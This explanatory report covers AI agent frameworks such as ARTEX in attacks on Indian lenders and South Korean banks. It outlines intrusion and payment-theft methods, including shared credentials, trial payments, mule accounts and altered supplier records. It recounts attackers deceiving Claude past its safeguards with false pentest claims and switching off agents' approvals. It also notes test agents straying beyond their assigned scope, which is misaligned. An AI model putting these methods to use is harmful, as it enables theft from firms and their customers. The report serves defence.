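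ARTEX was public for about three months before its developer withdrew it, and by then other users had made hundreds of "forks", or copies of the project under their own accounts. Huxiu's *CrowdStrike披露韩国多家银行遭AI渗透工具ARTEX攻击* (2026), published on the Chinese business site two days after the withdrawal, reports that backups of the source code and a Korean-language version were still online. The counts of live copies by Check Point and TechRadar date from about a month after the withdrawal. The French programming site Developpez.com also reports in *ARTEX* that people were still sharing the code widely and that the FBI had issued warnings about the threat.

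The withdrawal probably had some effect, because the original developer no longer improves the surviving copies and new users have to trust a stranger's version. But someone else can take over maintaining them, and an old copy still works against an organisation that has left a password publicly accessible.

Companies that rent out servers could also shut down the copies running on their machines. The published counts show that many copies are easy to find. But the companies would have to work out which customers were honest testers, and an attacker who lost one server could install the framework on another.

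### The dispute over publishing such tools

One argument for publishing attack tools openly is that defenders can study them. A bank can run a public tool against its own systems before a criminal does, and learn what the tool's activity looks like in its logs. Outside experts can also find the tool's weaknesses. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that two security teams showed how a system under attack by ARTEX could run code inside the container where the tool keeps its credentials. Such flaws might have lasted longer in a secret tool. An Indian company would still be unwise to try this on a real intruder, because section 43 of the Information Technology Act also protects the server the attacker is using, which may belong to another victim.

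Secrecy would also favour large security companies and intelligence agencies, which can build their own frameworks, over the small companies and independent researchers who depend on free ones. The closure of ARTEX ended support and updates for its honest users but didn't remove the copies criminals already had.

Opponents of publication can point to how quickly the misuse began. Scanners and exploit kits have been public for decades without letting every novice break into a bank, because using them well took years of practice. Frameworks remove much of the need for that practice. Huxiu's account of the South Korean case describes the attacker as a university student and an apparent beginner. Defenders also benefit more slowly. A lender that learns of ten weaknesses needs staff and money to fix them all, while an attacker with the same list needs only one that still works.

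Even when operators mean well, these tools can put third parties at risk. Joensen describes "scope drift", in which a framework moves from the system it has permission to test to one that only looks related. For example, a company's old internet address record may now point to someone else's server. In the Baldur test, ARTEX quickly began to consider unrelated companies that resembled the target. The Test agents in CERT-In's October advisory had also gone beyond their tasks.

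The case for openness is stronger for software that only finds and reports weaknesses than for software that also exploits them without asking anyone, because a thief needs a complete break-in and a defender can usually fix a flaw without one. A developer could publish the first kind and offer the second only to testers who prove who they are. That would inconvenience some honest researchers, and a determined criminal could still build the missing part or wait for a less cautious developer to publish it, but it would have made the South Korean student's task harder. It was too late to do this with ARTEX when Autumn-27 withdrew it, because other people already had the complete version.

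## The campaign against Indian financial firms

CERT-In gave the criminal campaign only a few sentences in its October 15 advisory. It said the attackers wanted money and had gone after "Indian entities", but it named no industry and did not explain how the attackers stole money once they had broken in. Two of its other advisories probably describe the same attacks in more detail. In CIAD-2026-0046, issued on October 9, CERT-In warned that criminals were abusing payment and disbursement APIs. Lenders and payment firms use disbursement APIs to order payouts, such as sending a loan to a new borrower. CERT-In updated that warning on November 4 in CIAD-2026-0058, its advisory on CRAFTY FALCON.

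The November advisory was a "critical" one, according to Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam-language newspaper. CERT-In called the threat "active and ongoing", as CNA reports.

### Is it one campaign?

CERT-In connects its October 9 and November 4 advisories. Deccan Chronicle describes the second as an update to the first, and the news agency IANS reports that CERT-In had seen a significant escalation in an ongoing campaign. CERT-In's account of the campaign in its October 15 advisory mentions neither payment APIs nor the October 9 warning, so it is an inference that all three advisories concern one campaign.

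The two descriptions have a good deal in common, though.

| | Campaign in the October 15 advisory | CRAFTY FALCON |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motive | Financial | Financial, through unauthorised transfers |
| Targets | "Indian entities" | Banks, NBFCs, fintech companies and similar firms |
| Tools | Publicly available frameworks built for security testing | The same kind of framework, with four named |
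| Repeat attacks | On victims that had not fully cleaned up | On victims that had not fully fixed their weaknesses |
| Payment systems | Not mentioned | The main target |

The repeat attacks are probably the best evidence that the two accounts describe a single campaign. In both, the attackers returned to organisations that had tried to repair their systems but missed something. The shared motive and tools are weaker evidence, because many criminals want money and anyone can download the tools. It would also be a little surprising if CERT-In had followed two such similar campaigns within a month without telling readers how to distinguish them.

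The wording of the October 15 advisory leaves some doubt about whether the attacks were a single campaign against financial firms. "Indian entities" could include hospitals and factories, and CERT-In could have written "financial firms" if it had meant only those. A financial motive would also fit attackers who demand a ransom or sell stolen data. The frameworks are free, so unrelated gangs could use them and would leave similar traces.

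CERT-In's November 20 advisory, on payment fraud and intrusions in other industries, doesn't settle whether these were separate campaigns. It opens with a list of threats CERT-In had recently warned about. "Exploitation of payment and disbursement systems" and "misuse of open-source agentic AI tools" are separate entries, but CERT-In was probably just listing its advisories one by one. AI-assisted attacks also have a separate entry, apparently a reference to the November 4 advisory, even though that advisory was an update on the payment attacks.

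The campaign described in CERT-In's October 15 advisory most likely includes CRAFTY FALCON's attacks and may also include attacks on firms outside finance. CERT-In reported in that advisory that attackers needed only a few hours between entry and final damage. If the campaign does not include CRAFTY FALCON's attacks, this finding may not hold for the payment thefts.

### The firms under attack

According to Deccan Chronicle, the campaign targeted non-banking financial companies, digital lending platforms, fintech firms, payment aggregators, payment service providers and cryptocurrency exchanges. IANS also lists banks, which were among the firms still reporting successful intrusions in November.

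An NBFC (non-banking financial company) is an Indian lender or finance firm without a bank licence. It cannot offer customers an ordinary current account, and it keeps its own money at a bank. When it pays out a loan, its software typically sends the bank an instruction through an API. A digital lending platform is an app or website that takes loan applications and often approves them within minutes, usually with money from a bank or an NBFC. "Fintech" is a loose term for technology companies that sell financial services, and it overlaps with most of the other categories.

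A payment aggregator collects customers' payments for many online shops and passes each shop its share. A payment service provider runs the technical side of such payments. A cryptocurrency exchange lets customers buy and sell digital currencies and usually holds the coins for them.

These firms all pay out money automatically, often to recipients they have never paid before. A factory pays mostly the same suppliers every month, so its accountant may well notice a large payment to an unknown account. A digital lender sends money to new borrowers all day, so one more first-time recipient looks normal, and customers would complain if a clerk held up every loan to check it.

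Who loses the money depends on the kind of firm. When thieves order a false loan payout, the money belongs to the lender or to the bank or investors that fund it. A payment aggregator mostly holds money it owes to shops. At an exchange, the stolen coins may belong to customers, who can lose their savings if the exchange cannot replace the coins.

Criminals may break into a bank's own systems, or they may break into a non-banking financial company (NBFC) and send the bank fraudulent payment instructions in the NBFC's name. In the second case, the bank may carry out the instructions even though its systems are working as designed.

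### How the attackers get in

CERT-In's outline combines many incidents, so a particular theft may not include every stage. Attackers usually start with a system that the victim has left reachable from the internet. IANS lists testing environments, cloud infrastructure, application flaws and compromised credentials among the ways they get in.

A testing environment is a copy of a company's software on which programmers try out changes before customers see them. It should contain invented data and be closed to outsiders, but a lender may open one to a contractor for a few weeks and forget to close it. Because no customer depends on it, staff are slower to update it and less likely to watch it. An attacker's agent that is scanning thousands of addresses will still find it.

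In the November advisory, CERT-In described attackers who moved from test systems into live ones because the two shared credentials. Security specialists call moving between systems inside the same organisation "lateral movement". Breaking into a test system would do little harm if nothing in it worked elsewhere, but a programmer might have copied the real settings file into it to save time, including the password to the payment server.

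The attackers also sent their traffic through trusted third-party services to get past security controls, according to IANS. Companies commonly let traffic from well-known internet services through their filters because their staff and software depend on those services. Blocking the services would stop the attacker but also disrupt much of the company's work.

### From a trial payment to a large one

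Once inside the payment system, the attackers made low-value transactions, which IANS says they used to test compromised systems before trying larger transfers. A small payment that goes through shows that the credential works, the receiving account accepts money and no alarm has stopped the transfer.

Small payments are also easy to overlook in India, where lenders often send one rupee to a new borrower's account to confirm that it exists and is in the right name. A thief's trial payment could go unnoticed among thousands of these checks, known as "penny drops". An employee who did notice it might reasonably take it for a technical test and think the sum too small to justify calling the security team at night.

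The thief then makes the large transfers through the victim's own APIs. This does not require breaking into the bank that holds the money, because a payout order with a valid credential and the right format looks like the victim's usual ones. If the order also comes from the victim's own server, the bank has few technical reasons to refuse it. The bank can still catch the theft if it notices something unusual about the payment, such as its size or forty others sent in the same minute.

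The attackers also used modified mobile applications, IANS reports. A lender's app normally shows customers only the actions they are allowed to take, and a careless programmer may rely on this and let the server accept whatever the app sends. Someone who alters a copy of the app can then send requests that the genuine one would never make. A properly built server checks every request and rejects unauthorized ones, even if they come from an altered app.

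CERT-In reported the theft of wallet keys at cryptocurrency exchanges. A wallet key is a secret number that authorises transfers from a wallet, so anyone who has it can move the coins to another wallet. Usually no bank is involved that could hold or reverse the payment. Once the coins have moved, the exchange can trace them on the currency's public ledger but generally cannot recover them without help from whoever holds them next.

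### Moving the money and hiding the traces

The Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre, gives the fullest account of what happens to the stolen money. *I4C, CERT-In Warn Banks And Fintech Firms Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks*, a report from the news agency ANI in Free Press Journal, says the money goes to "mule" accounts, which are bank accounts that criminals use to receive and pass on stolen funds. The account holders may have rented them out for a fee, sometimes without knowing what they would be used for.

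The thieves may spread the accounts over several banks and then quickly transfer or withdraw the money through two national payment systems that run day and night. The Immediate Payment Service (IMPS) credits the recipient within seconds, and National Electronic Funds Transfer (NEFT) settles payments in half-hourly batches.

Spreading stolen money across many accounts makes it harder to stop. If a thief sends a lender's money to twenty accounts at eight banks, each bank sees only two or three deposits, which may not look unusual. The lender has to reach all eight banks before the account holders empty the accounts. If the thief has already moved the money to a second set of accounts, the first eight banks can only report where it went.

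According to I4C, the perpetrators then delete records and hide their tracks to hinder the investigation. This probably delays the victim more than it protects the perpetrators. A lender with missing logs may need days to work out which payouts were false and how the intruders got in, and until then it cannot be sure that it has fixed the weakness they used. But the intruders cannot delete the records of the banks that sent and received the money, so the lender can still find the false payments by comparing those banks' statements with its list of approved loans.

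### Weekends and holidays

The attackers increasingly struck at weekends, on holidays and at other times when fewer people were watching, according to IANS. This timing suits payment theft because IMPS and NEFT also run on Sundays, when many of the people who could recognise a false payment are off work. An employee who spots one may have to find a manager with the authority to suspend all payouts, and that manager will hesitate because doing so also stops the loans that real customers are waiting for.

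CERT-In issued the November advisory on a Wednesday, four days before Diwali, when much of Indian business slows down or closes. Whether or not CERT-In chose the date for that reason, a lender that read the warning promptly still had time to add cover to its usual skeleton staff for the holiday.

An agent can work at any hour, so the preference for holidays must come from the people directing it. They evidently know the Indian calendar or looked it up. Looking it up takes only a minute, so the timing of the thefts does not point to a particular country.

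### I4C's warning

I4C coordinates Indian police work on cybercrime and runs the national helpline where victims report online fraud. It focuses mainly on catching criminals and recovering money, while CERT-In focuses mainly on protecting computer systems. I4C's National Cybercrime Threat Analysis Unit and CERT-In jointly issued the warning reported on November 5, which Hindustan Times covered in *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers* (2026).

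I4C said that financially motivated attackers had used AI agents to help them attack banks, NBFCs and fintech companies. It found unauthorised transactions of several crore rupees (a crore is ten million) through disbursement systems and APIs "in individual cases". In October, CERT-In had described break-ins by AI agents and payouts through disbursement APIs separately, whereas I4C described them together. That makes a single campaign more plausible but does not confirm it, because ANI's report of the warning mentions neither CRAFTY FALCON nor the October 15 advisory.

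I4C also named an entry point that IANS does not list, the pages where customers file complaints. Lenders have to keep these pages open to the public. A page may accept attachments and pass them to staff or other internal software, and if it handles them insecurely, an attacker can use it to reach systems that are otherwise well protected.

I4C advised banks to look for failed attempts to use NBFCs' access tokens from addresses not on the approved list, according to webindia123's *14C warns Banks, NBFCs of AI-powered Cyberattacks* (2026), a fuller copy of the ANI report with the centre's name misprinted in the headline. An access token is a credential that a program presents with each request, and a bank can choose to accept it only from certain computers. The advice suggests that thieves had stolen tokens and tried them from their own machines. A thief who fails that way might then send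 the same order from inside the NBFC's network, where the bank's address check would not stop it. Repeated failures would therefore be an early sign to the bank that an NBFC's token had been stolen, perhaps before the NBFC knew.

I4C also told firms to block any payout until all earlier checks, such as proof of identity and approval, are complete. In a well-designed lending system, the payout is the last of several steps, and the software confirms each step before moving to the next. If the payout step accepts any order with a valid credential, a thief can skip the application and approval and request the money directly. I4C does not say in which cases this happened, but it would explain how attackers could take crores without creating fake borrowers.

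### Three lenders in the news

CERT-In did not name any victims in its October 15 account of the campaign. IANS, however, ends its report on CRAFTY FALCON by mentioning three lenders that suffered cyberattacks earlier in October: State Bank of India, AU Small Finance Bank and Spandana Sphoorty. State Bank of India is the country's largest bank and is mostly owned by the government. AU is a much smaller private bank. Spandana Sphoorty is a non-banking financial company that makes small loans, mainly to women in rural areas, although IANS groups it with "leading banking firms".

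IANS does not say that these were CRAFTY FALCON's victims, though a reader could infer it. It gives no source for the statement, does not describe any of the three attacks and does not report whether any money went missing. The sentence is background of the kind news agencies add to show that a subject is topical.

The three attacks partly fit the campaign, since they all took place in the month of the first warning and all hit organisations that lend money. Spandana Sphoorty fits best, because NBFCs come first on Deccan Chronicle's list of targets. But large banks face attacks constantly, and "cyberattack" can mean anything from a flood of junk traffic that slows a website to the theft of customer files. The date is weak evidence when the method is unknown. Attribution would require more specific evidence, such as payouts through the lender's own API to mule accounts, or traces of one of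 the four frameworks that CERT-In named.

CERT-In must know who at least some of the victims are, because they have reported successful intrusions to it. It has reasons not to name them. A lender that expects publicity may report late or say as little as the law allows, and customers might withdraw their money from a sound bank after seeing it on a list of victims. But without the names, borrowers whose records an intruder may have read cannot take precautions, and security teams at other lenders cannot ask a victim what went wrong. CERT-In could reduce this harm without embarrassing any victim by publishing the number of victims in each category and a typical loss.

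### How much the thieves took

CERT-In gave no total for the campaign in October, and the reports on its November advisory don't give one either. I4C's phrase "multi-crore" means at least twenty million rupees in some individual cases, but does not indicate how many.

The only larger figure comes from Madhyamam (2026), another Malayalam newspaper, which reported from New Delhi that cyber fraudsters had taken more than 300 crore rupees (3 billion) from NBFCs in three months. The report appeared on November 16, so the period would run from about mid-August and cover both of CERT-In's warnings on payment theft.

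Madhyamam's summary does not link this total to CRAFTY FALCON's campaign. Fraudsters can steal from an NBFC without hacking, for instance by applying for loans with forged papers, so the total may include ordinary fraud that has nothing to do with AI. It also leaves out any losses at the banks, payment firms and exchanges that the campaign targeted. The campaign's cost could therefore be lower or higher than the total.

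The 300 crore figure also doesn't show how many firms were robbed. It could represent sixty thefts of 5 crore each or ten of 30 crore. The difference matters to a regulator because sixty thefts would suggest a weakness common to much of the industry, while ten large ones might be explained by a few badly run lenders.

It is also unclear how much the victims recovered. Banks can freeze stolen money in mule accounts and eventually return it, so a lender's final loss may be well below the amount stolen. But the lender also has to pay for an investigation and repairs, and may have to suspend lending until they are finished.

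### Who the attackers may be

Analysts give a name like CRAFTY FALCON to a set of intrusions they believe are connected, usually because the tools, methods or servers match. The name lets investigators share findings before they know who is responsible. They may later find that one name covers two gangs, or that two names refer to the same gang.

News reports use this name in different ways. Deccan Chronicle's headline refers to an "AI Cyber Gang", which suggests a single group, while IANS applies the name to the campaign. IANS's use is more cautious, because several crews could be running the same frameworks against the same kinds of firm, perhaps with advice from one another. The repeat attacks are consistent with either reading, since one gang may have returned to a victim it knew or sold its access to another gang.

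CERT-In has not accused any government, and the thefts look like ordinary crime. A spy with access to a bank's systems would normally want to stay unnoticed, and emptying an account would attract attention. But states sometimes steal for money, as North Korea's hackers have done on a large scale, so a financial motive alone does not rule out a government.

The mule accounts are a more useful clue. IMPS and NEFT pay into accounts at Indian banks, so somebody had to obtain such accounts to receive the stolen money. A framework can find an exposed server on its own, but recruiting account holders and collecting the cash generally takes people in India. The operators may live abroad and buy this service from a local gang, or they may be in India themselves. Either way, the rupee thefts very probably involved accomplices in the country.

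Those accomplices are also the easiest to find. Indian banks have to check a customer's identity before opening an account, so the police at least have a name and a branch to start from, even if the papers are forged or the holder is a labourer who rented out the account for a small sum. The trail from there to the person who ran the agents could be long. The cryptocurrency thefts offer no such starting point, because a thief can create a new wallet in seconds without proving their identity.

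## What automation changed: speed, parallel work and repeat attacks

In October CERT-In claimed that the criminal campaign differed from older ones in its speed, its use of several agents at once and its repeat attacks. It gave each of these three claims one sentence, with no number of cases and no timeline of any intrusion. Outsiders can only ask whether the claims are plausible and compare them with better-documented attacks elsewhere.

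### From days to a few hours

CERT-In measures the time from initial access to "final impact", which it does not define. This is presumably when the money leaves if the victim is a lender, but it could be the theft of files for another victim.

The agency also does not explain where the older figure of "days" comes from. If the same gang had robbed similar lenders by hand in July and with agents in September, the tools would be the most likely cause of the difference. If the figure comes from ransomware gangs, which often spend days finding and copying files before they lock them, part of the difference comes from comparing two kinds of crime.

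Agents very probably save time, because a person breaking in by hand has to read the scanner's results, look up each piece of software, correct scripts that fail, and stop to sleep. Poireault (2026), in *India Warns of New AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks Targeting Financial Sector*, reports one trace of this in CERT-In's November findings. CRAFTY FALCON produced many custom scripts, with versions that did the same thing appearing in rapid succession, which CERT-In took as a sign of AI-written code. This is good evidence that the attackers used AI, but it does not show how much time they saved.

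Automation has also saved defenders time. Woori Financial Group, a South Korean banking group, launched an AI penetration-testing platform called Xint in May, and The Korea Times (2026) reports that the platform has shortened the group's security assessments.

But gangs can also be fast without agents. In announcing its yearly threat-hunting report, CrowdStrike (2026) described an incident in which the criminal group SNARKY SPIDER went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes, and mentioned no AI agent. The group specialises in cloud software that staff reach through a single login, so one stolen account can give access to many services. A lender faces a similar risk if its payment server accepts a stolen password. India's instant payment systems then move the money as quickly for a human thief as for an agent.

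The measurement may also be wrong. Someone may have stolen or bought the credential weeks before the gang used it, and the thieves deleted logs. An investigator who can see only the last login will think the intrusion was shorter than it was. CERT-In's analysts may have allowed for this, but they have not published how they dated the entry.

In May, CrowdStrike (2026) made the same general claim about the financial sector worldwide, that attackers were using AI to shorten the time from access to impact. It also reported that intrusions with a person at the keyboard had risen 43% in two years. CERT-In is therefore probably right about the direction of the change, but nobody has published enough to say how much of it AI agents caused.

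### What a daily log review would catch

In a hypothetical case, a lender's security employee reviews the system logs at the same time each day, and an intrusion is equally likely to begin at any time. If the intrusion lasts three days, the employee reviews the logs three times while it is under way. If it lasts three hours, a review takes place during it only if it begins in the three hours before that review, a 3 in 24 (12.5%) chance. Otherwise the employee finds the traces after the money has gone, on average ten and a half hours after the intrusion ended.

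Employees also miss things. If they have the same 60% chance of noticing an intrusion in progress at each review, the lender catches the three-day intrusion about 94% of the time and the three-hour one 7.5% of the time.

In practice, lenders usually have some automatic alarms as well, which would narrow the gap, but thieves can widen it by starting just after the review or on a holiday when nobody does one. CERT-In had already told organisations in its May blueprint that they could no longer rely only on periodic checks, and its later advice includes round-the-clock monitoring.

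### Several agents at once

CERT-In says the campaign involved multi-agent operations that ran in parallel "for hours to days". The claim that the attackers needed only a few hours probably counts time from the moment of entry, which would explain the difference. Before that, the agents may have spent a day or more scouting the victim's public systems, and they may also have been working on other victims. If the scouting did take that long, a lender that watches its internet-facing servers could have more warning than "a few hours" suggests.

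Parallel work speeds up an attack on a single victim, but only up to a point. One agent can list the servers while another reads a settings file and a third tries the customer app, and the frameworks let them share what they find. But no agent can use a password until one of them has found it, so ten agents will not finish ten times as fast. Agents attacking different lenders avoid this limit because none has to wait for another. CERT-In does not say which kind of parallel work it saw. Attacks on many lenders at once would be the greater danger to the industry, since a small gang could rob a dozen firms over one weekend.

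CERT-In also does not say how many agents there were or how its analysts recognised them. It calls the parallel work "consistent with the documented multi-agent capability of these tools", which may mean that the analysts saw a lot of simultaneous activity and matched it to what the tools can do. Such activity could have other causes, since ordinary scanners have checked thousands of addresses at once for decades, several people can share a job, and two unrelated intruders can find the same exposed password. In its November 20 advisory, on other industries, CERT-In used the looser phrase "multiple agents or automated workers".

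A task list from an attacker's server would settle the question. CERT-In found many copies of the frameworks, so it may have one.

### Second attacks within days

Some of the firms attacked a second time had already acted on official advice. According to Poireault, CERT-In sent some financial firms a restricted warning in early October about criminals abusing payment APIs. Those firms made repairs, but attackers hit them again, and CERT-In blamed "incomplete remediation". Remediation here means closing the weakness, replacing any credential the intruder could have seen and removing anything the intruder left behind.

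Repeat attacks take little effort with agents. If a framework has saved its findings from the first attack, its operator can have it recheck every one for a weakness the victim forgot to fix, a task a human attacker would find tedious. Even an agent with no saved findings may find the same way in, as the Test agents did.

Criminals were returning to their victims long before they had AI agents. An intruder may have left a backdoor or sold the access to another gang. CERT-In does not say whether "at greater scale" means more money, more systems or more accounts. Payment thieves begin with tiny test transfers, so a patient human would also attempt a larger theft after the first one worked.

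It would help to know how CERT-In judged that a repair was incomplete. If its staff inspected the systems before the second attack, the finding shows that partial repairs are dangerous. If they inferred it from the second attack, the claim is close to true by definition, since any firm breached twice has evidently missed something. CERT-In doesn't count the firms that made partial repairs and were not breached again, or those that repaired everything and were breached through a new weakness. Without those counts, nobody can work out how much a partial repair raises the risk.

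### The South Korean bank hacks

The attacks on South Korean financial firms in late September and early October are much better documented, because the attacker left the evidence publicly accessible. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, reports that CrowdStrike's researchers traced the attacks to one internet address. The machine there hosted a copy of ARTEX and an open folder containing a document in Chinese that instructed an AI model how to carry out penetration tests. A second address, in Hong Kong, led to records of the attacker's sessions with Claude Code.

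The attacker mainly used ARTEX to find weaknesses and break into particular services. The attacker reportedly got into one bank through a service where brokers check the progress of loan applications, and into another through a system that supports employees' mobile work. Shinhan Bank reported that the breach affected 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000.

The number of known victims rose as the authorities investigated. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reported on October 6 that hackers had breached at least seven institutions and exposed the data of at least 68,000 people. Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, reported that by October 22 regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 financial companies and put the number of people affected at roughly 100,000.

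These attacks may not all be the work of one person. CrowdStrike had not confirmed how many organisations its suspect reached. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reported that on October 8 police were still considering both an individual and an organised group. Smalley mentions 33 internet addresses used in the hacks, which could belong to servers rented by one person or have been used by several people.

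CrowdStrike did not publish a percentage for the AI's share of the work. When Moon asked what the AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do, Adam Meyers, who oversees the team that investigated, replied "All of it." He meant technical skills such as finding flaws in websites and getting them to return the contents of their databases. But he also said the attacks succeeded because the systems had almost no security. Cisco Talos studied how attackers use AI models and found that novices had limited success, while advanced users built far more capable tools. Meyers's account and the Talos finding can both be right if the Korean side systems were weak enough for a novice with a good tool to break into.

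The attacker still made the decisions around the break-ins. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters report, says the attacker asked Claude where criminals usually sell stolen Korean data and wanted help finding sales groups on Telegram. Bot Mutiny adds that the records contained no specific plan for making money from the data. The attacker seems to have broken in first and thought about buyers afterwards. The thieves in India needed their mule accounts first, so their crime took more human preparation than the Korean one, even if the tools were the same.

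The attacker also made human errors, leaving the folders open and having Claude write a résumé that contained a Telegram account and a home town. These details may be false. The records give both a birth year of 2007 and an age of 26, and a man who answered the phone number CrowdStrike published told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter.

This case supports CERT-In's account of parallel work better than its account of speed. Meyers told reporters that AI agents let one human attack many organisations in a very short time, and the campaign reached several banks within about two weeks. But the reports don't give the time from entry to theft at any single bank, which CERT-In says has shrunk.

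### A spying campaign and a crew run by Telegram

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations that September. Campus Technology's *Cyber Espionage Campaign Exploits Claude Code Tool to Infiltrate Global Targets* (2025) lists technology companies, financial firms, government agencies and chemical manufacturers among the targets. The attackers breached only a small number. Anthropic was highly confident that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. People picked the targets and then tricked the model into bypassing its safeguards.

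Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points, such as deciding to move from scouting to breaking in. It also reported that the operators had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included credentials that did not work or public information presented as secret. Anthropic could see what its model did, so its estimate has some basis, but it could see much less of what the operators did elsewhere, and their share may have been larger.

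A criminal case from 2026 is closer to the Indian one. The security company CloudSEK found an operator's entire home folder exposed on the internet, containing tools, credentials and stolen data. The operator ran several AI coding agents at once, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and assigned them tasks through Telegram. The agents worked on one campaign that attacked any vulnerable system on the internet and another that aimed to steal from cryptocurrency firms and DeFi organisations, which offer financial services through programs on a blockchain.

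The operator had switched off every safety approval, so the agents ran commands without waiting for approval. They were autonomous in that sense, but one person was managing them and could in principle have stopped them at any time. The transcripts contain prompts that a person had typed, including a reusable Chinese text that falsely described the work as an authorised penetration test. The operator also followed the agents' progress over Telegram.

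The two criminal cases became known because the operators were careless, and the spying case because the attackers used a model whose maker was monitoring its use. Criminals who protect their servers and run their own models would leave much less evidence. These cases may therefore make attackers who use agents look clumsier than they typically are.

### How well "autonomous" and "machine speed" fit the Indian attacks

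CERT-In used the phrase "machine speed" in the heading above its October claims. The phrase fits individual steps, such as scanning a network or rewriting a script that has just failed, which software can do in seconds. It fits a whole theft less well, because a skilled human crew with a working password could also finish one in a few hours. The thieves also preferred weekends and holidays, so a gang that had found a way in might have waited days to use it.

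In November CERT-In went further and said the tools let attackers "execute complete attack chains autonomously at machine speed". This describes what the tools can do, but CERT-In has not published a case of an Indian theft that ran from start to finish without a person. The IANS version in Prokerala makes the weaker claim that the tools can carry out large parts of an attack with little human help. The foreign cases support that wording, since in each, agents did much of the technical work while people set the tasks.

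In India, people must at least have decided to rob financial firms and arranged the accounts that received the money, and they almost certainly chose to attack on holidays. It is less clear whether people or agents made the decisions in between. After a one-rupee trial payment went through, an agent could have ordered the large transfer on its own, or it could have reported back and waited for a person to approve it. "Largely automated, under human direction" is a fair description until CERT-In publishes more. Most of the remaining uncertainty could be resolved with an anonymised timeline of one theft that marks each step as an agent's or a person's.

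## AI-driven intrusions outside finance

On November 20, 2026, CERT-In issued another critical advisory, CIAD-2026-0062, about attacks on organisations other than banks and lenders. *Abuse of Business Payment Workflows and Use of AI-Driven Agentic Offensive Frameworks across Sectors* reported that thieves had altered business records so that organisations paid the wrong party. It also reported that attackers had used agentic offensive frameworks (AOFs) against companies, government bodies and universities. CERT-In linked only the framework attacks to AI, but some news coverage also linked the payment fraud to AI.

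### Payment fraud at service providers

CERT-In had received reports of unauthorised payments involving organisations outside the financial sector. Some of these organisations were technology companies that support "government-linked payment workflows". CERT-In gives no examples, but such a company might run the software a state department uses to pay its building contractors. Others were platforms that handle payouts to vendors or business partners, as a food delivery app does when it pays restaurants.

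The attackers who stole from lenders sent false orders through payment APIs. Outside finance, attackers changed the records that determine who gets paid, or the arrangements for approving payments, and then let the normal process send the money. CERT-In describes this as misuse of business applications "rather than direct exploitation of payment APIs alone", so some attackers may have abused APIs too.

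An accounts department mostly checks the payment itself, such as whether the invoice is genuine and the right manager has approved it. It checks the supplier's bank details less often, and these may be years old. According to CERT-In, the attackers exploited gaps in how organisations verify and review changes to such records.

A service provider is an attractive target because many clients use its software. An intruder who can edit one department's supplier list may be able to edit every other department's too. Webindia123's *CERT-In flags unauthorised payments beyond financial sector* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI, mentions that CERT-In asked providers to keep their clients' systems separate. CERT-In seems to have made this request with that risk in mind.

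### How a changed record passes every check

In an invented example, a state education department owes a printer 1.8 million rupees for textbooks. It pays suppliers through a technology company's portal, which stores each supplier's name, tax number and bank account. On Monday an intruder logs in with a support employee's stolen password and replaces the printer's account number with a mule account's, leaving the name and tax number unchanged. The printer's real invoice arrives on Wednesday and goes through the usual checks.

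| Check | What the checker compares | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invoice | The bill with the order and the delivery note | Genuine, since the books arrived |
| First approval | The name and amount on the portal with the invoice | They match |
| Second approval | The same details, and the amount with the budget | They match, and the money is available |
| Bank | The portal's credential and the format of the order | Both valid |
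| Monthly reconciliation | The bank statement with the portal's list of payments | They match, because both show the mule account |

The bank in this example pays by account number and does not compare names. The department learns of the theft a month later, when the printer asks for payment, and by then the mule account is empty.

The second approval adds little protection because both officers read the same altered record. According to Webindia123, CERT-In warned that several approvals inside one provider's system may offer limited protection if an intruder has compromised that system. An officer who compared the account number with the one in the printer's original paper contract would have caught the change.

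The intruder could also change who approves invoices. If the portal let the intruder add a fake supplier and make a stolen account the only approver for its invoices, the department would pay for goods or services it never received. No real supplier would be waiting for the money, so the theft could stay hidden until an audit.

None of these steps requires AI. A dishonest employee could do the same in a few minutes, and criminals were diverting payments by changing suppliers' bank details long before AI agents existed.

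### Frameworks used against companies, government and universities

CERT-In found the framework attacks through its own threat hunting. The targets were enterprises, technology and other service providers, government organisations, and academic and research institutions. KBY Technologies' *CERT-In Advisory*, an article from a British technology company's news desk, summarises the five techniques on CERT-In's list:

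- automated scouting for exposed systems and possible ways in
- fast preparation and adjustment of exploits for known flaws, partly by studying software updates
- several agents or automated workers running at once, to scout and to look for accounts and permissions that give more access
- scripts and requests that change when an attempt fails or the target system responds
- the use of valid credentials, ordinary administrative functions and trust between systems to get further in

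"Trust between systems" means that one system accepts users another has already checked. A university's library system, for example, may admit anyone logged in to the main campus network, so one student's stolen password gives access to both.

CERT-In had already reported some of these techniques in its November 4 advisory on financial firms. The main addition is the range of targets, which is unsurprising because an operator can use a framework against a research institute as easily as against a lender. Organisations outside finance may have been less prepared, since CERT-In's October 9 and November 4 warnings were about financial firms and a university's security team had little reason to study them.

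CERT-In was also more careful about speed this time. Earlier in the month it had written of complete attacks "at machine speed". IANS's *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (2026) quotes it as saying only that AOFs reduce manual effort and "can shorten the time between reconnaissance and subsequent attack stages". Reconnaissance comes before the attacker gets in, so this neither confirms nor weakens the October claim about the hours after entry.

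### Motive and damage

CERT-In calls the payment fraud "financially motivated", but its heading for the framework attacks, "AOF-enabled intrusion activity across sectors", gives no motive. The reports by Reuters, ANI and IANS don't give one either. Some of the attackers may have belonged to the profit-seeking campaign in the October 15 advisory, whose targets CERT-In described only as "Indian entities". Others may have been spies, who have an obvious interest in government offices, or gangs that wanted a service provider's access to its clients.

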